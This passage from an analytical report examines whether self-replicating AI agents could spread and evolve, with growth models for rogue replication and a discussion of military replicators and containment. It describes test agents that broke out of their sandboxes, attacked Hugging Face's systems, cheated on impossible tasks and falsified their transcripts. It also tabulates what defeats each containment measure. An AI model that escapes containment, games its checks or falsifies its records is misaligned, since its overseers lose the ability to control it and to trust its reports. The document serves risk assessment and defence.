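No system has a clear yes in all four columns. The systems that evolve new abilities do so in an environment that people keep running, while those that spread in the open gain new abilities only when people write them. Defence money has gone to both kinds, but as far as the public record shows, no defence-funded program has combined evolving new abilities with spreading in the open.

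The pattern is partly technical. Evolution has worked best where programs often still run after random changes, as Tierra's template addressing helped them do. Programs on an ordinary operating system are much more likely to break. But people's choices also explain much of the pattern. Ray kept Tierra inside a simulated computer partly because he feared creating a worm that kept changing. Stuxnet's developers presumably wanted identical copies, since a mutated worm might sabotage the wrong plant. Hardly anyone has tried to build a program with all four abilities, so the lack of one is fairly weak evidence that it can't be done.

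### Two possible counter-examples

The macro viruses are the strongest exception, because some versions that Word damaged could still reproduce and pass on the damage. Antivirus software may also have removed some versions more effectively than others, which would be selection. If so, the viruses evolved on ordinary computers without anybody planning it, though they gained no new abilities.

The other candidate is a hobby project from Colorado. In *unit*, Liedle (2026) describes a program that copies itself, mutates, and exchanges code with other copies over the internet, and calls it "artificial life deployed as infrastructure". Each copy contains an interpreter for Forth, a very terse programming language. A Forth program is a flat string of words, so it usually still runs after a word is added or deleted. This reasonably addresses Ray's worry about brittleness.

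A person has to install unit on each new computer, because it starts its offspring on the computer it is already using. Most of the evolution happens in a pool of 50 short programs inside each copy, which unit scores with a formula. A program that gives the right answer gets 1,000 points, minus 10 for each word. The standard task is to output the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and the best programs do it in 11 words, which matches the shortest known solution. Later versions make harder tasks out of solved ones, using rules that Liedle wrote.

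In those versions, each copy also uses up "energy" when it computes and reproduces. A copy that runs out slows down but does not die, so selection on whole copies is weak at best. The program had about 225 downloads when Liedle first published it, and any user could quit it. It is more like the internet reserve Ray proposed in the 1990s than like a worm.

### Variation that leaves the copying intact

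A program that combined the two halves would need heritable changes that are sometimes useful and rarely stop it from copying itself. It would also need enough computers to run on and would have to reproduce faster than people removed it.

Hintze's experiments are good evidence of how the first requirement can go wrong. Selection had switched mutation off in some populations, so Hintze tried to prevent this by giving zero fitness to any model identical to its parent. All 80 populations run under this rule died out, either because damage accumulated or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

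Abilities decayed when selection did not reward them. One lineage was selected for copying accurately with little computation. It cut the computation per copy more than 20,000-fold but lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to earlier ones. Another lineage began with 100 facts, and after 300 steps its model could answer only 84 of the questions about them. Even the lineage that learned to catch blocks damaged its own mutation routine, which could no longer write three of the twelve letters it used.

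A wild population of AI agents would probably face similar pressure. The language model uses far more computing power than any other part of an agent, so a variant that could spread without one would need much less hardware. Unless reasoning helped the agents copy themselves or hide, selection might turn them into something close to an ordinary worm.

Harmful mutations are a serious obstacle for a program that relies on random errors for variation, but a smaller one for an agent that can use a capable language model to write code. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's modified agents still worked, a much higher share than usually still works after random changes to machine code. Hintze asked language models to write a program that would train a new model to reproduce the same program. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters,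 but none of the smaller models that Hintze ran locally did.

### How R determines growth

A population that starts with ten copies and has a reproduction number, R, of 1.2 will grow to about 380 copies after 20 generations (10 × 1.2^20). If R is 0.9, it will shrink to about one copy (10 × 0.9^20), which will probably leave no lasting line of descendants.

The gap between growth and extinction can be small. If the number of copies an agent makes is proportional to how long it lasts, shortening each agent's lifetime by a quarter would lower R from 1.2 to 0.9.

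Luck also matters when there are few copies. Suppose that each copy produces an average of 1.2 offspring (R = 1.2) and that the number follows a Poisson distribution. A single copy's line then has about a 69% chance of dying out. Releasing ten copies instead of one reduces the chance that every line dies out to about 2%.

How fast a population grows depends on generation time as well as R. At an R of 1.2, a population of ten needs about 63 generations to reach a million. That would take less than three days if a generation lasted an hour, but nearly two years if it lasted ten days.

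### Estimating R for an AI agent

For an agent that breaks into other people's computers, R is roughly

R = suitable machines tried per day × success rate × days before shutdown

Only some of the values in the table below are measured. The 33% success rate comes from Air and colleagues' tests of Qwen3.6-27B on undefended targets, and it excludes refusals. Their ten-day figure for detecting an intrusion is a median for companies in general, and nobody knows how well it applies to a stolen GPU. The other values are assumptions chosen to show how much the answer can change.

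| Situation | Suitable machines tried per day | Success rate | Days before shutdown | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets as easy as Palisade's | 1 (assumed) | 33% (measured) | 10 (from ordinary intrusions) | 3.3 |
| Suitable machines are scarce | 0.2 (assumed) | 33% (measured) | 10 (from ordinary intrusions) | 0.7 |
| Targets are well defended | 1 (assumed) | 3% (assumed) | 10 (from ordinary intrusions) | 0.3 |
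| Owners notice quickly | 1 (assumed) | 33% (measured) | 2 (assumed) | 0.7 |
| A smaller model that runs on more machines | 5 (assumed) | 10% (assumed) | 3 (assumed) | 1.5 |

An agent with the measured success rate and a ten-day lifetime would need to find only about one suitable machine every three days to keep R at 1. If the success rate fell to 3% on better-defended machines, the agent would need to find more than three a day.

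The average time before shutdown matters more than the median. If half the copies lasted ten days or less but a few ran for a year on a neglected server, those few could make most of the new copies.

An agent could also rent its computers. Air and colleagues give a price of $1 to $2 an hour for a single suitable GPU, so each copy would have to earn about $730 to $1,460 a month to keep running, and twice that to pay for one more copy. Their tests did not measure whether an agent could earn this much.

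### Agents that work together

The formula assumes that every agent works alone. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) considers how a population would grow if the agents cooperated. This is a practical question because agents shared discoveries on a message board during the Hugging Face attack.

They begin with agents that work separately. Let N be the number of agents, q the chance that one attempt to add agents succeeds, κ the average number that a success adds, and μ the share of existing agents lost during the time τ that an attempt takes. Then

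τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

Whatever its size, the population grows if κq is greater than μ. This is the same condition as R above 1, since an agent in this model makes κq/μ others on average before it is lost.

Cooperation changes this because larger groups succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka replace q with a success rate that depends on N:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much group size helps. In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to maintain their numbers, so R is 0.5 and the group shrinks. With β at 0.035, p(N) reaches 20% at about 463 agents. A population that starts above that size grows, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect.

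The threshold is very sensitive to β. Halving β to 0.0175 raises the threshold from 463 agents to about 13,400, and doubling β lowers it to about 86. Nobody has measured β for agents that try to copy themselves. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents.

Two of their assumptions also favour growth. They assume that a success adds agents in proportion to the existing population, which means suitable computers never run out, and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. They acknowledge both and call the model a toy that is not meant to make precise predictions. It is mainly useful as a warning that a test of a few agents, such as Palisade's, might not reveal what several hundred could do.

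The threshold would also help defenders. If individual agents could not sustain a population alone, defenders would only have to remove enough copies to push the population below the threshold. It would then tend to shrink by itself.

### METR's assessments of rogue replication

According to Air and colleagues, METR introduced "rogue replication" in 2024 as a distinct threat. The term covers agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, whether or not they evolve.

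In late 2025 METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and judged it very unlikely that similar models would become capable of rogue replication over the following six months unless progress sped up sharply.

METR based its argument on an estimate that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a margin of error from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then extrapolated aggressively from past progress and got an upper estimate of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. Agents at that level would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. One of METR's examples of such a task was setting up a language model so that it keeps running through hardware failures, which is close to what a replicating agent would have to do.

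METR also argued that agents do worse in messy conditions than on its tests. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic mistakes when asked to stock a vending machine. A rogue agent would have to avoid such mistakes while fraud investigators and the police were looking for it.

The argument is sensible, but it applied only for a limited time, and METR said that a breakthrough could overturn it. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances without verifying them, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text.

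METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was less reassuring. METR examined whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could set up a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running without anyone approving it or knowing about it. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust, and it expected the robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact their own confidential information or withdraw before approving its use.

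The two assessments cover different situations. An agent inside an AI company already has suitable computers around it, while a wild population would have to find or rent them. The 2026 report is therefore better evidence about whether agents could start a rogue deployment than about whether a population could survive on the open internet.

### Whether a wild population could sustain itself

The first sceptical argument is that few servers have suitable GPUs. Hintze also expects that the size of current language models would make their covert spread easy to detect.

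R would also fall as an outbreak went on. The first copies would take the easiest machines, leaving harder ones for later copies, and defenders would learn what to look for, as they did with Stuxnet and WannaCry. A population with an R of 3 in the first week would still die out if R dropped to 0.5 in the second and stayed there. To last, the agents would have to keep finding new weaknesses or machines about as fast as people closed off the old ones.

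The main reply is that capable models are shrinking. Air and colleagues point out that Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself most reliably in their tests, is below the 40 billion parameters that the research group Epoch AI sets as the limit for a top consumer graphics card. If such models can spread between gaming computers, many more machines become suitable. Air and colleagues also did little to optimise their agents. Agents that failed after starting to make a copy usually did so because file transfers were slow or the model ran out of working memory for text. Better software could probably fix some of these problems.

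This is a good reply about hardware, but it applies much less to defenders. A smaller model increases the number of machines an agent can run on without making each copy last longer, and someone playing a game may notice another program using the graphics card. Surviving removal therefore looks like the hardest requirement now. Nobody has measured how well AI agents do this, though METR's 2026 assessment judged that they could start a rogue deployment but not make it robust. Finding computing resources is the next hardest requirement, and it is getting easier. Variation is probably third, if the agent carries a model that can write working code.

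### Evolution by selection and by redesign

An agent that can write code could change in two ways, and they differ enormously in speed.

Suppose one copy in 1,000 has an inherited feature that helps it leave 10% more surviving copies than the others. Selection would spread that feature to half the population in about 72 generations. If a generation lasted ten days, this would take about two years, giving defenders plenty of time to study the new variant.

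An agent that redesigns its successors could put an improvement into every later copy it makes. The Darwin Gödel Machine took roughly four hours to produce and test each new agent. A redesigning agent could also respond to a specific obstacle, such as a new antivirus rule, whereas a random mutation is unrelated to the problem. But the agent could just as quickly give all its offspring the same mistake, with no researcher to run tests or restore an older version.

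One version of this is Hintze's untested proposal to copy the weights and then train each copy further. Hintze calls it "Lamarckian self-modification", because the offspring inherit what their parent acquired, and argues that it would not be Darwinian evolution and so would not count as life under a Darwinian definition. That seems too strict. Nehaniv's conditions require heritable differences that affect how many offspring an individual leaves, but they don't require those differences to arise at random. If several agents redesigned their successors in different ways, selection would favour the designs that left the most surviving copies, even if the agents had made the changes for some other purpose.

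## Why a defence-funded replicator alarms safety researchers

When a network's owners try to delete self-replicating software, the variants that are hardest to delete will tend to leave the most copies. If the copies pass on their differences, the population becomes harder to remove over time, whatever its makers wanted. This worry applies to any evolving software. A military replicator adds to it because armed forces want software that nobody can find, and a clean-up that misses one copy may have to start again.

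### The argument from selection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known case that evolution could turn AI against people, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection acts on anything that varies, passes on its differences, and leaves more or fewer copies because of them.
2. AI systems meet these conditions, since developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones and keep those that do well.
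3. Selection often favours selfish traits, which spread a system at the expense of others.
4. The most common AI systems are therefore likely to have selfish traits, even if nobody wanted them.

An AI can be "selfish" in this sense without having a motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI's behaviour as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, because people then have less control over them. Hendrycks expects much of the pressure to come from competition between companies and between armed forces.

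The third step is the most doubtful. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems undergo selection in a minimal sense but deny that selfishness follows. *The selfish machine* points out that the usual conditions for natural selection are a bare minimum, and that real cases differ in how faithfully things copy themselves and how smoothly their success changes with small alterations. When people choose which variants reproduce, they can select for docility, as breeders of domestic animals did. According to the abstract reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry and Friederich still agree with Hendrycks that highly intelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

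For a military replicator, this concession matters more than the disagreement. Boudry and Friederich are reassuring about AI because people control its reproduction, but a sponsor that released a replicator on an adversary's network would deliberately give up much of that control. The remaining protection would be a lack of heritable variation, since identical copies, such as Stuxnet's, cannot evolve however long they circulate.

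### Breeders and ecosystems

Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry draw a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026. In their "breeder" scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment, as it did among Tierra's parasites and hosts.

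In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) consider breeding less likely to end in catastrophe but do not think it safe. A cow bred to give more milk is no better at escaping from the farmer, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape control. They add that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. If an agent passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about one in 1,000. That may be tolerable for a single agent, but at that rate a population of 100,000 copies would contain about 100 failures.

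A replicator does not need great intelligence to do harm. The rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without a brain, and *Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots could do significant damage with the intelligence of an animal.

The warning most relevant to containment appears in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper. Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

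Repeated clean-ups could quickly make a population of replicators resistant. Suppose a million copies are circulating and one in 1,000 has an inherited feature that lets it survive a clean-up half the time. The clean-up removes 99.9% of the others. About 500 resistant copies and 1,000 others survive, so the resistant share rises from 0.1% to 33%. If the population regrows and defenders repeat the same clean-up, the share reaches 99.6%. A feature that increased offspring by only 10% would need dozens of generations to spread as far.

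The calculation assumes that the feature already exists and that copies inherit it. Stuxnet and WannaCry went through many clean-ups without evolving because they had almost no variation of this kind. Selection could also make a replicator less harmful than its makers intended, even as it became harder to remove, because a copy that left a computer working might outlast one that crashed it. The sponsor would then no longer have a working weapon but would still have to remove the copies.

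Boudry mainly objects that Müller and his co-authors overstate how close such evolution is. In reply, they describe the Fudan experiments as self-replication without explicit prompting and Palisade's as "unauthorized" self-copying. Neither description fits well, since Palisade's agents were following instructions and the one Fudan scenario that didn't mention copying still made it an obvious option.

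Müller and colleagues also appeal to precaution. They write that because societal collapse is a possible outcome, the only acceptable course is "addressing the risks according to the worst possible outcomes" that experts consider credible. A general could accept this principle and reach the opposite conclusion, since the general might count an adversary building a replicator first among the worst outcomes.

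Rana and Singh (2026) say in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the breeder and ecosystem categories will be hard to regulate without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model. For a military tool, such an assessment could test whether copies inherit one another's changes, whether some variants survive removal more often than others, and whether R is above 1.

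### When helping people pays

In some conditions, selection can favour AI that benefits people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI lineages whose members share weights and infrastructure, so that one fault can disable all of them. Helping people slows a lineage's growth somewhat in normal times, but if people restore only the systems that have helped them, it also lets the lineage survive such a failure.

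The following numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not come from their paper. In four generations out of five, an instance that ignores people leaves three copies, and one that helps them leaves two. In one generation out of five, at random, a shared fault disables everything, and people restore just the helpful instances. If a share f of the lineage helps people, its long-run growth rate per generation is

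0.8 × ln(3 − f) + 0.2 × ln(f)

The rate is highest when f is 0.6. A lineage that never helps grows faster at first, but the first fault wipes it out.

If the unhelpful instances can restore themselves half the time, the last term becomes 0.2 × ln(0.5 + 0.5f), and the best value of f falls to zero. In this example, helping is no longer worthwhile once self-restoration works more than about 43% of the time. Lo and Zhao find the same kind of threshold in their general model, along with a minimum accuracy that people need when choosing which systems to restore.

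A replicator built to survive on hostile networks would be on the wrong side of both thresholds. Its designers would want it to recover without help, and the network's owners would delete every copy they found, however it had behaved towards anyone else. Lo and Zhao also find that if evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties can make evading the evaluators more worthwhile than complying. The model leaves out a great deal and can't predict how soon any of this would matter, but it identifies dependence on people as a safeguard that a military designer would have reasons to remove.

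### One missed copy

The release of a replicator may be impossible to undo. The replicator can regrow from one working copy, no clean-up of other people's computers is perfect, and the conditions that let the population grow the first time may still hold.

If 10,000 copies exist and defenders have a 99.9% chance of removing each one, about ten will remain on average, and the chance of removing them all is about one in 22,000. To have a 95% chance of complete removal, defenders could miss only about one copy in 195,000.

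Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would probably appear within 50 to 100 years. J. Doyne Farmer was then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and Alletta Belin worked at a law firm. They applied this worry to weapons, calling the military uses of artificial life "particularly frightening" and mentioning battlefield robots and satellite warfare. They hoped that governments would agree on treaties to suppress such uses before they existed. Nuclear arsenals had proved politically hard to dismantle, and self-reproducing war machines might be physically impossible to control even if everyone agreed to get rid of them.

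Their most detailed military scenario comes from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which self-reproducing weapons satellites evolve into a hostile ecosystem around a planet. They also assert, without much argument, that a war between artificial armies would certainly destroy the participants. Their stronger argument is that a ban has to come before deployment, because removing the weapons afterwards may be impossible. This argument doesn't depend on how the weapons would behave.

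Farmer and Belin thought artificial life might become humanity's most beautiful creation, and that shunning it without deeper thought would show "a shallow anthropocentrism". But they wrote that all responsible researchers kept self-copying programs in specialised environments where the programs could not reach the computer's operating system. An agency that wanted a replicator to persist in the open would have to abandon that practice.

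The best reply to the argument from irreversibility is that defenders only have to keep R below 1, not find every copy. Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, but vaccination keeps several others rare. Copies of Stuxnet and WannaCry survived the main clean-ups but did not start new outbreaks of the same size, because most computer owners had fixed the flaws the worms used. This reply works well for a worm that stays the same, but less well if the surviving copies can change or carry a model capable of finding new weaknesses. The two arguments are therefore much stronger together.

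### What a military sponsor wants

Containing a replicator requires the ability to find, trace and remove it, which a defence agency wants to deny its target. Any feature that helps the agency contain the replicator may also help the target, so the agency has a reason to leave it out. ECHOTRIBBLE, a real programme, shows this conflict in its reported requirements, which include stealth, infrequent reporting and the ability to work without a connection.

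A sponsor could reduce the conflict by giving its copies a cryptographic check, so that they responded to a stop order only the sponsor could issue. Copies that listened for the order without transmitting would reveal little. But the order would not reach a copy on an isolated network, and a copy that had lost the check would not respond to it.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. Outsiders helped to stop earlier worms, but they could not review a classified one in advance. Congressional committees can question officials about secret programmes, but they are not equipped to test a replicator and cannot publish the code for others to test.

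Rivalry might also encourage haste. An essay on nanotechnology in the archives of the Foresight Institute, which promotes the technology, argued that powerful new weapons would put rivals under pressure to start building up first, and that untested and secret arsenals would weaken each side's confidence that it could resist an attack. Some of this also applies to software. Inspectors can't count copies of a self-replicating program the way they count missiles, so each side would have to guess what the other had, and a worried government would probably guess high.

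### Reasons to do the research anyway

Applied to replicators, Pugh's argument from adversaries is a serious reason to study how such software would behave, but a weaker reason to build a weapon. Owning a replicator does not remove an enemy's copies, and a secret replicator does not deter anyone. If it leaks, it may even help the enemy, as EternalBlue did.

Defenders do need to study replicators, above all to fill the gap in the evidence about their survival. Researchers could measure how long agents survive attempts to remove them from a closed network, using identical copies that cannot pass on changes. They could study evolution separately, as Ray did, in a language that no real processor can run. Separate experiments would miss anything that emerges only when survival and evolution are studied together, but they would answer most of a defender's questions at far less risk.

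Armed forces are also better equipped than most laboratories to run such tests. The Pentagon's National Cyber Range, which DARPA started, can imitate a large network and wipe it afterwards. But a range is useful only if it can contain the program under test. In July 2026, a well-funded AI company found that its own test environment could not contain the program it was testing.

### The Hugging Face incident

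OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another, but they had access to a shared service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI, agents had been misusing that service for two months.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
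|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on the service, then used it to reach the internet | A team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | On-call staff traced an alert to the tests and advised that there was no need to stop them |
| 4–6 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known routes, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
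| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet through a different flaw | No response until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began containment on 20 July |

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents believed that a scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than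 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

The incident is strong evidence that isolation can fail. The agents got out through a service that OpenAI had provided so that they could get the software they needed for their work. Blocking one route delayed them by a few days. The monitoring systems raised alarms, but the staff who saw them did not realise how serious they were, and the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board. By the time OpenAI detected the later activity, Hugging Face had already cut the agents off.

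An agent's own records may also be unreliable. About 7% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined had falsified some entries, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed larger ones. A sponsor relying on sparse reports from its replicators would have even less evidence to check them against.

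OpenAI points out that it had switched off safeguards for the test, and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never intended to release. The incident is therefore limited evidence about ordinary products. These facts are less reassuring about weapons, because a safeguard that makes a model refuse to attack computers would stop an agent designed to attack them from doing its job.

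The incident is poor evidence about replication because OpenAI launched the agents, and the message board grew as more of them found it. On 12 July a large number of runs ended at once, for reasons METR could not establish. They included all the central coordinators METR had identified, and the attack weakened considerably, whereas a population of replicators would have been making replacements.

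The agents also did not evolve in the sense of passing changes to offspring. Something a little like heredity did occur on the message board, where one agent's method could outlast that agent and spread to others, as the falsification technique did. OpenAI also says the research model had been in training during the weeks when agents had a message board and access to the internet. The training may have taught the model to look for both, though OpenAI's account doesn't establish that it did. If so, it would be an example of the problem Müller and his co-authors see in breeding, where selection for getting results also rewards getting around controls.

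The Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot".

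### What defeats each containment measure

| Measure | How it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Gives copies no route to other computers | A connection left open for convenience, an unknown flaw, or a person who carries a copy out |
| Copy limit | Stops copying after a set number of copies or generations | A limit that covers only one route, or a copy that loses the limit |
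| Expiry date | Shuts down every copy on the same day | A wrong clock, damage before the date, or a copy that loses the date |
| Supplied resource | Makes copies depend on something their makers control | A substitute, theft of the resource, or a mission that requires independence |
| Outside removal | Lets other people find and delete copies | Stealth, neglected machines, or copies that change faster than scanners |

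A copy limit can be much more effective than Stuxnet's, which applied separately to each removable drive. If every copy carries a generation count, copying stops after the fifth generation, and each copy makes three more, one original can never lead to a population of more than 364. This limit holds even if nobody finds the copies.

A replicator can lose its copy limit or expiry date and go on copying itself, just as a bacterium can lose its kill switch. Combining several limits helps against random damage, but much less against an agent that can rewrite its own code, since it could delete them all in one revision.

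Dependence on a supplied resource is harder for a replicator to lose. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, describes two such designs for physical replicators. In the "vitamin" design, a machine needs an ingredient it cannot make. In the "broadcast" design, it receives its instructions from outside instead of carrying them. The survey claims that these designs almost eliminate the possibility of replication outside a very controlled setting.

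Software could imitate the vitamin design with a permission that expired after, say, ten days and supplied something the program needed to run. This would be safer than a stop order, because a copy that lost contact with its makers would shut down instead of carrying on. An agent's language model would be a poor choice of vitamin if it had open weights, since a copy could download another. The drawback for a military sponsor is that copies on an isolated network would have to finish within ten days, and extending the permission to make the tool more useful would also make a lost copy more dangerous.

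Isolation and outside removal do not depend on the replicator's code staying intact, so they complement the built-in limits well. But a sponsor that releases a stealthy tool gives up these two measures more completely than any others. Müller and his co-authors say that human control over AI reproduction must be absolute. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they propose requiring human approval before an AI system can deploy or host itself, and reviewing the changes that one version passes to the next. A laboratory could apply both rules to its own systems, but not to a replicator working alone on an enemy's network.

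### Which rules apply

The most relevant US rule seems to be Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Applied to a replicator, this would mean limiting how long it can operate and where it can spread.

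But the January 2023 version of the directive, like the 2012 original, expressly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Unless the Pentagon has since removed this exclusion, ECHOTRIBBLE does not need the directive's special approvals. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine also points towards more autonomy.

The law of war still applies. US defence policy requires lawyers to review new weapons, and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* extends this to weapons that use cyber capabilities, though it adds that not every cyber capability is a weapon. In a closely related example, the manual says that a destructive virus programmed to spread uncontrollably through civilian internet systems would be unlawful because it could not distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

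The legality of a military replicator may depend on whether its makers can show that they can contain it. That is a demanding test if reviewers apply it strictly, but they would have to rely on the sponsor's own estimates of how far the copies would spread. Lawyers also review a particular version of a weapon, and if a replicator could evolve, its descendants would soon differ from the version they reviewed. To keep the review valid, the sponsor would have to prevent copies from inheriting changes or keep retrieving them for inspection.

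Governments have banned self-reproducing weapons before. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, prohibits developing and stockpiling germs as weapons, though it has no inspection system to enforce the ban. It does not cover software, and no treaty specifically bans self-replicating cyber weapons. The agreement Farmer and Belin hoped for in 1990 would still have to come from governments competing to put AI agents on one another's networks.
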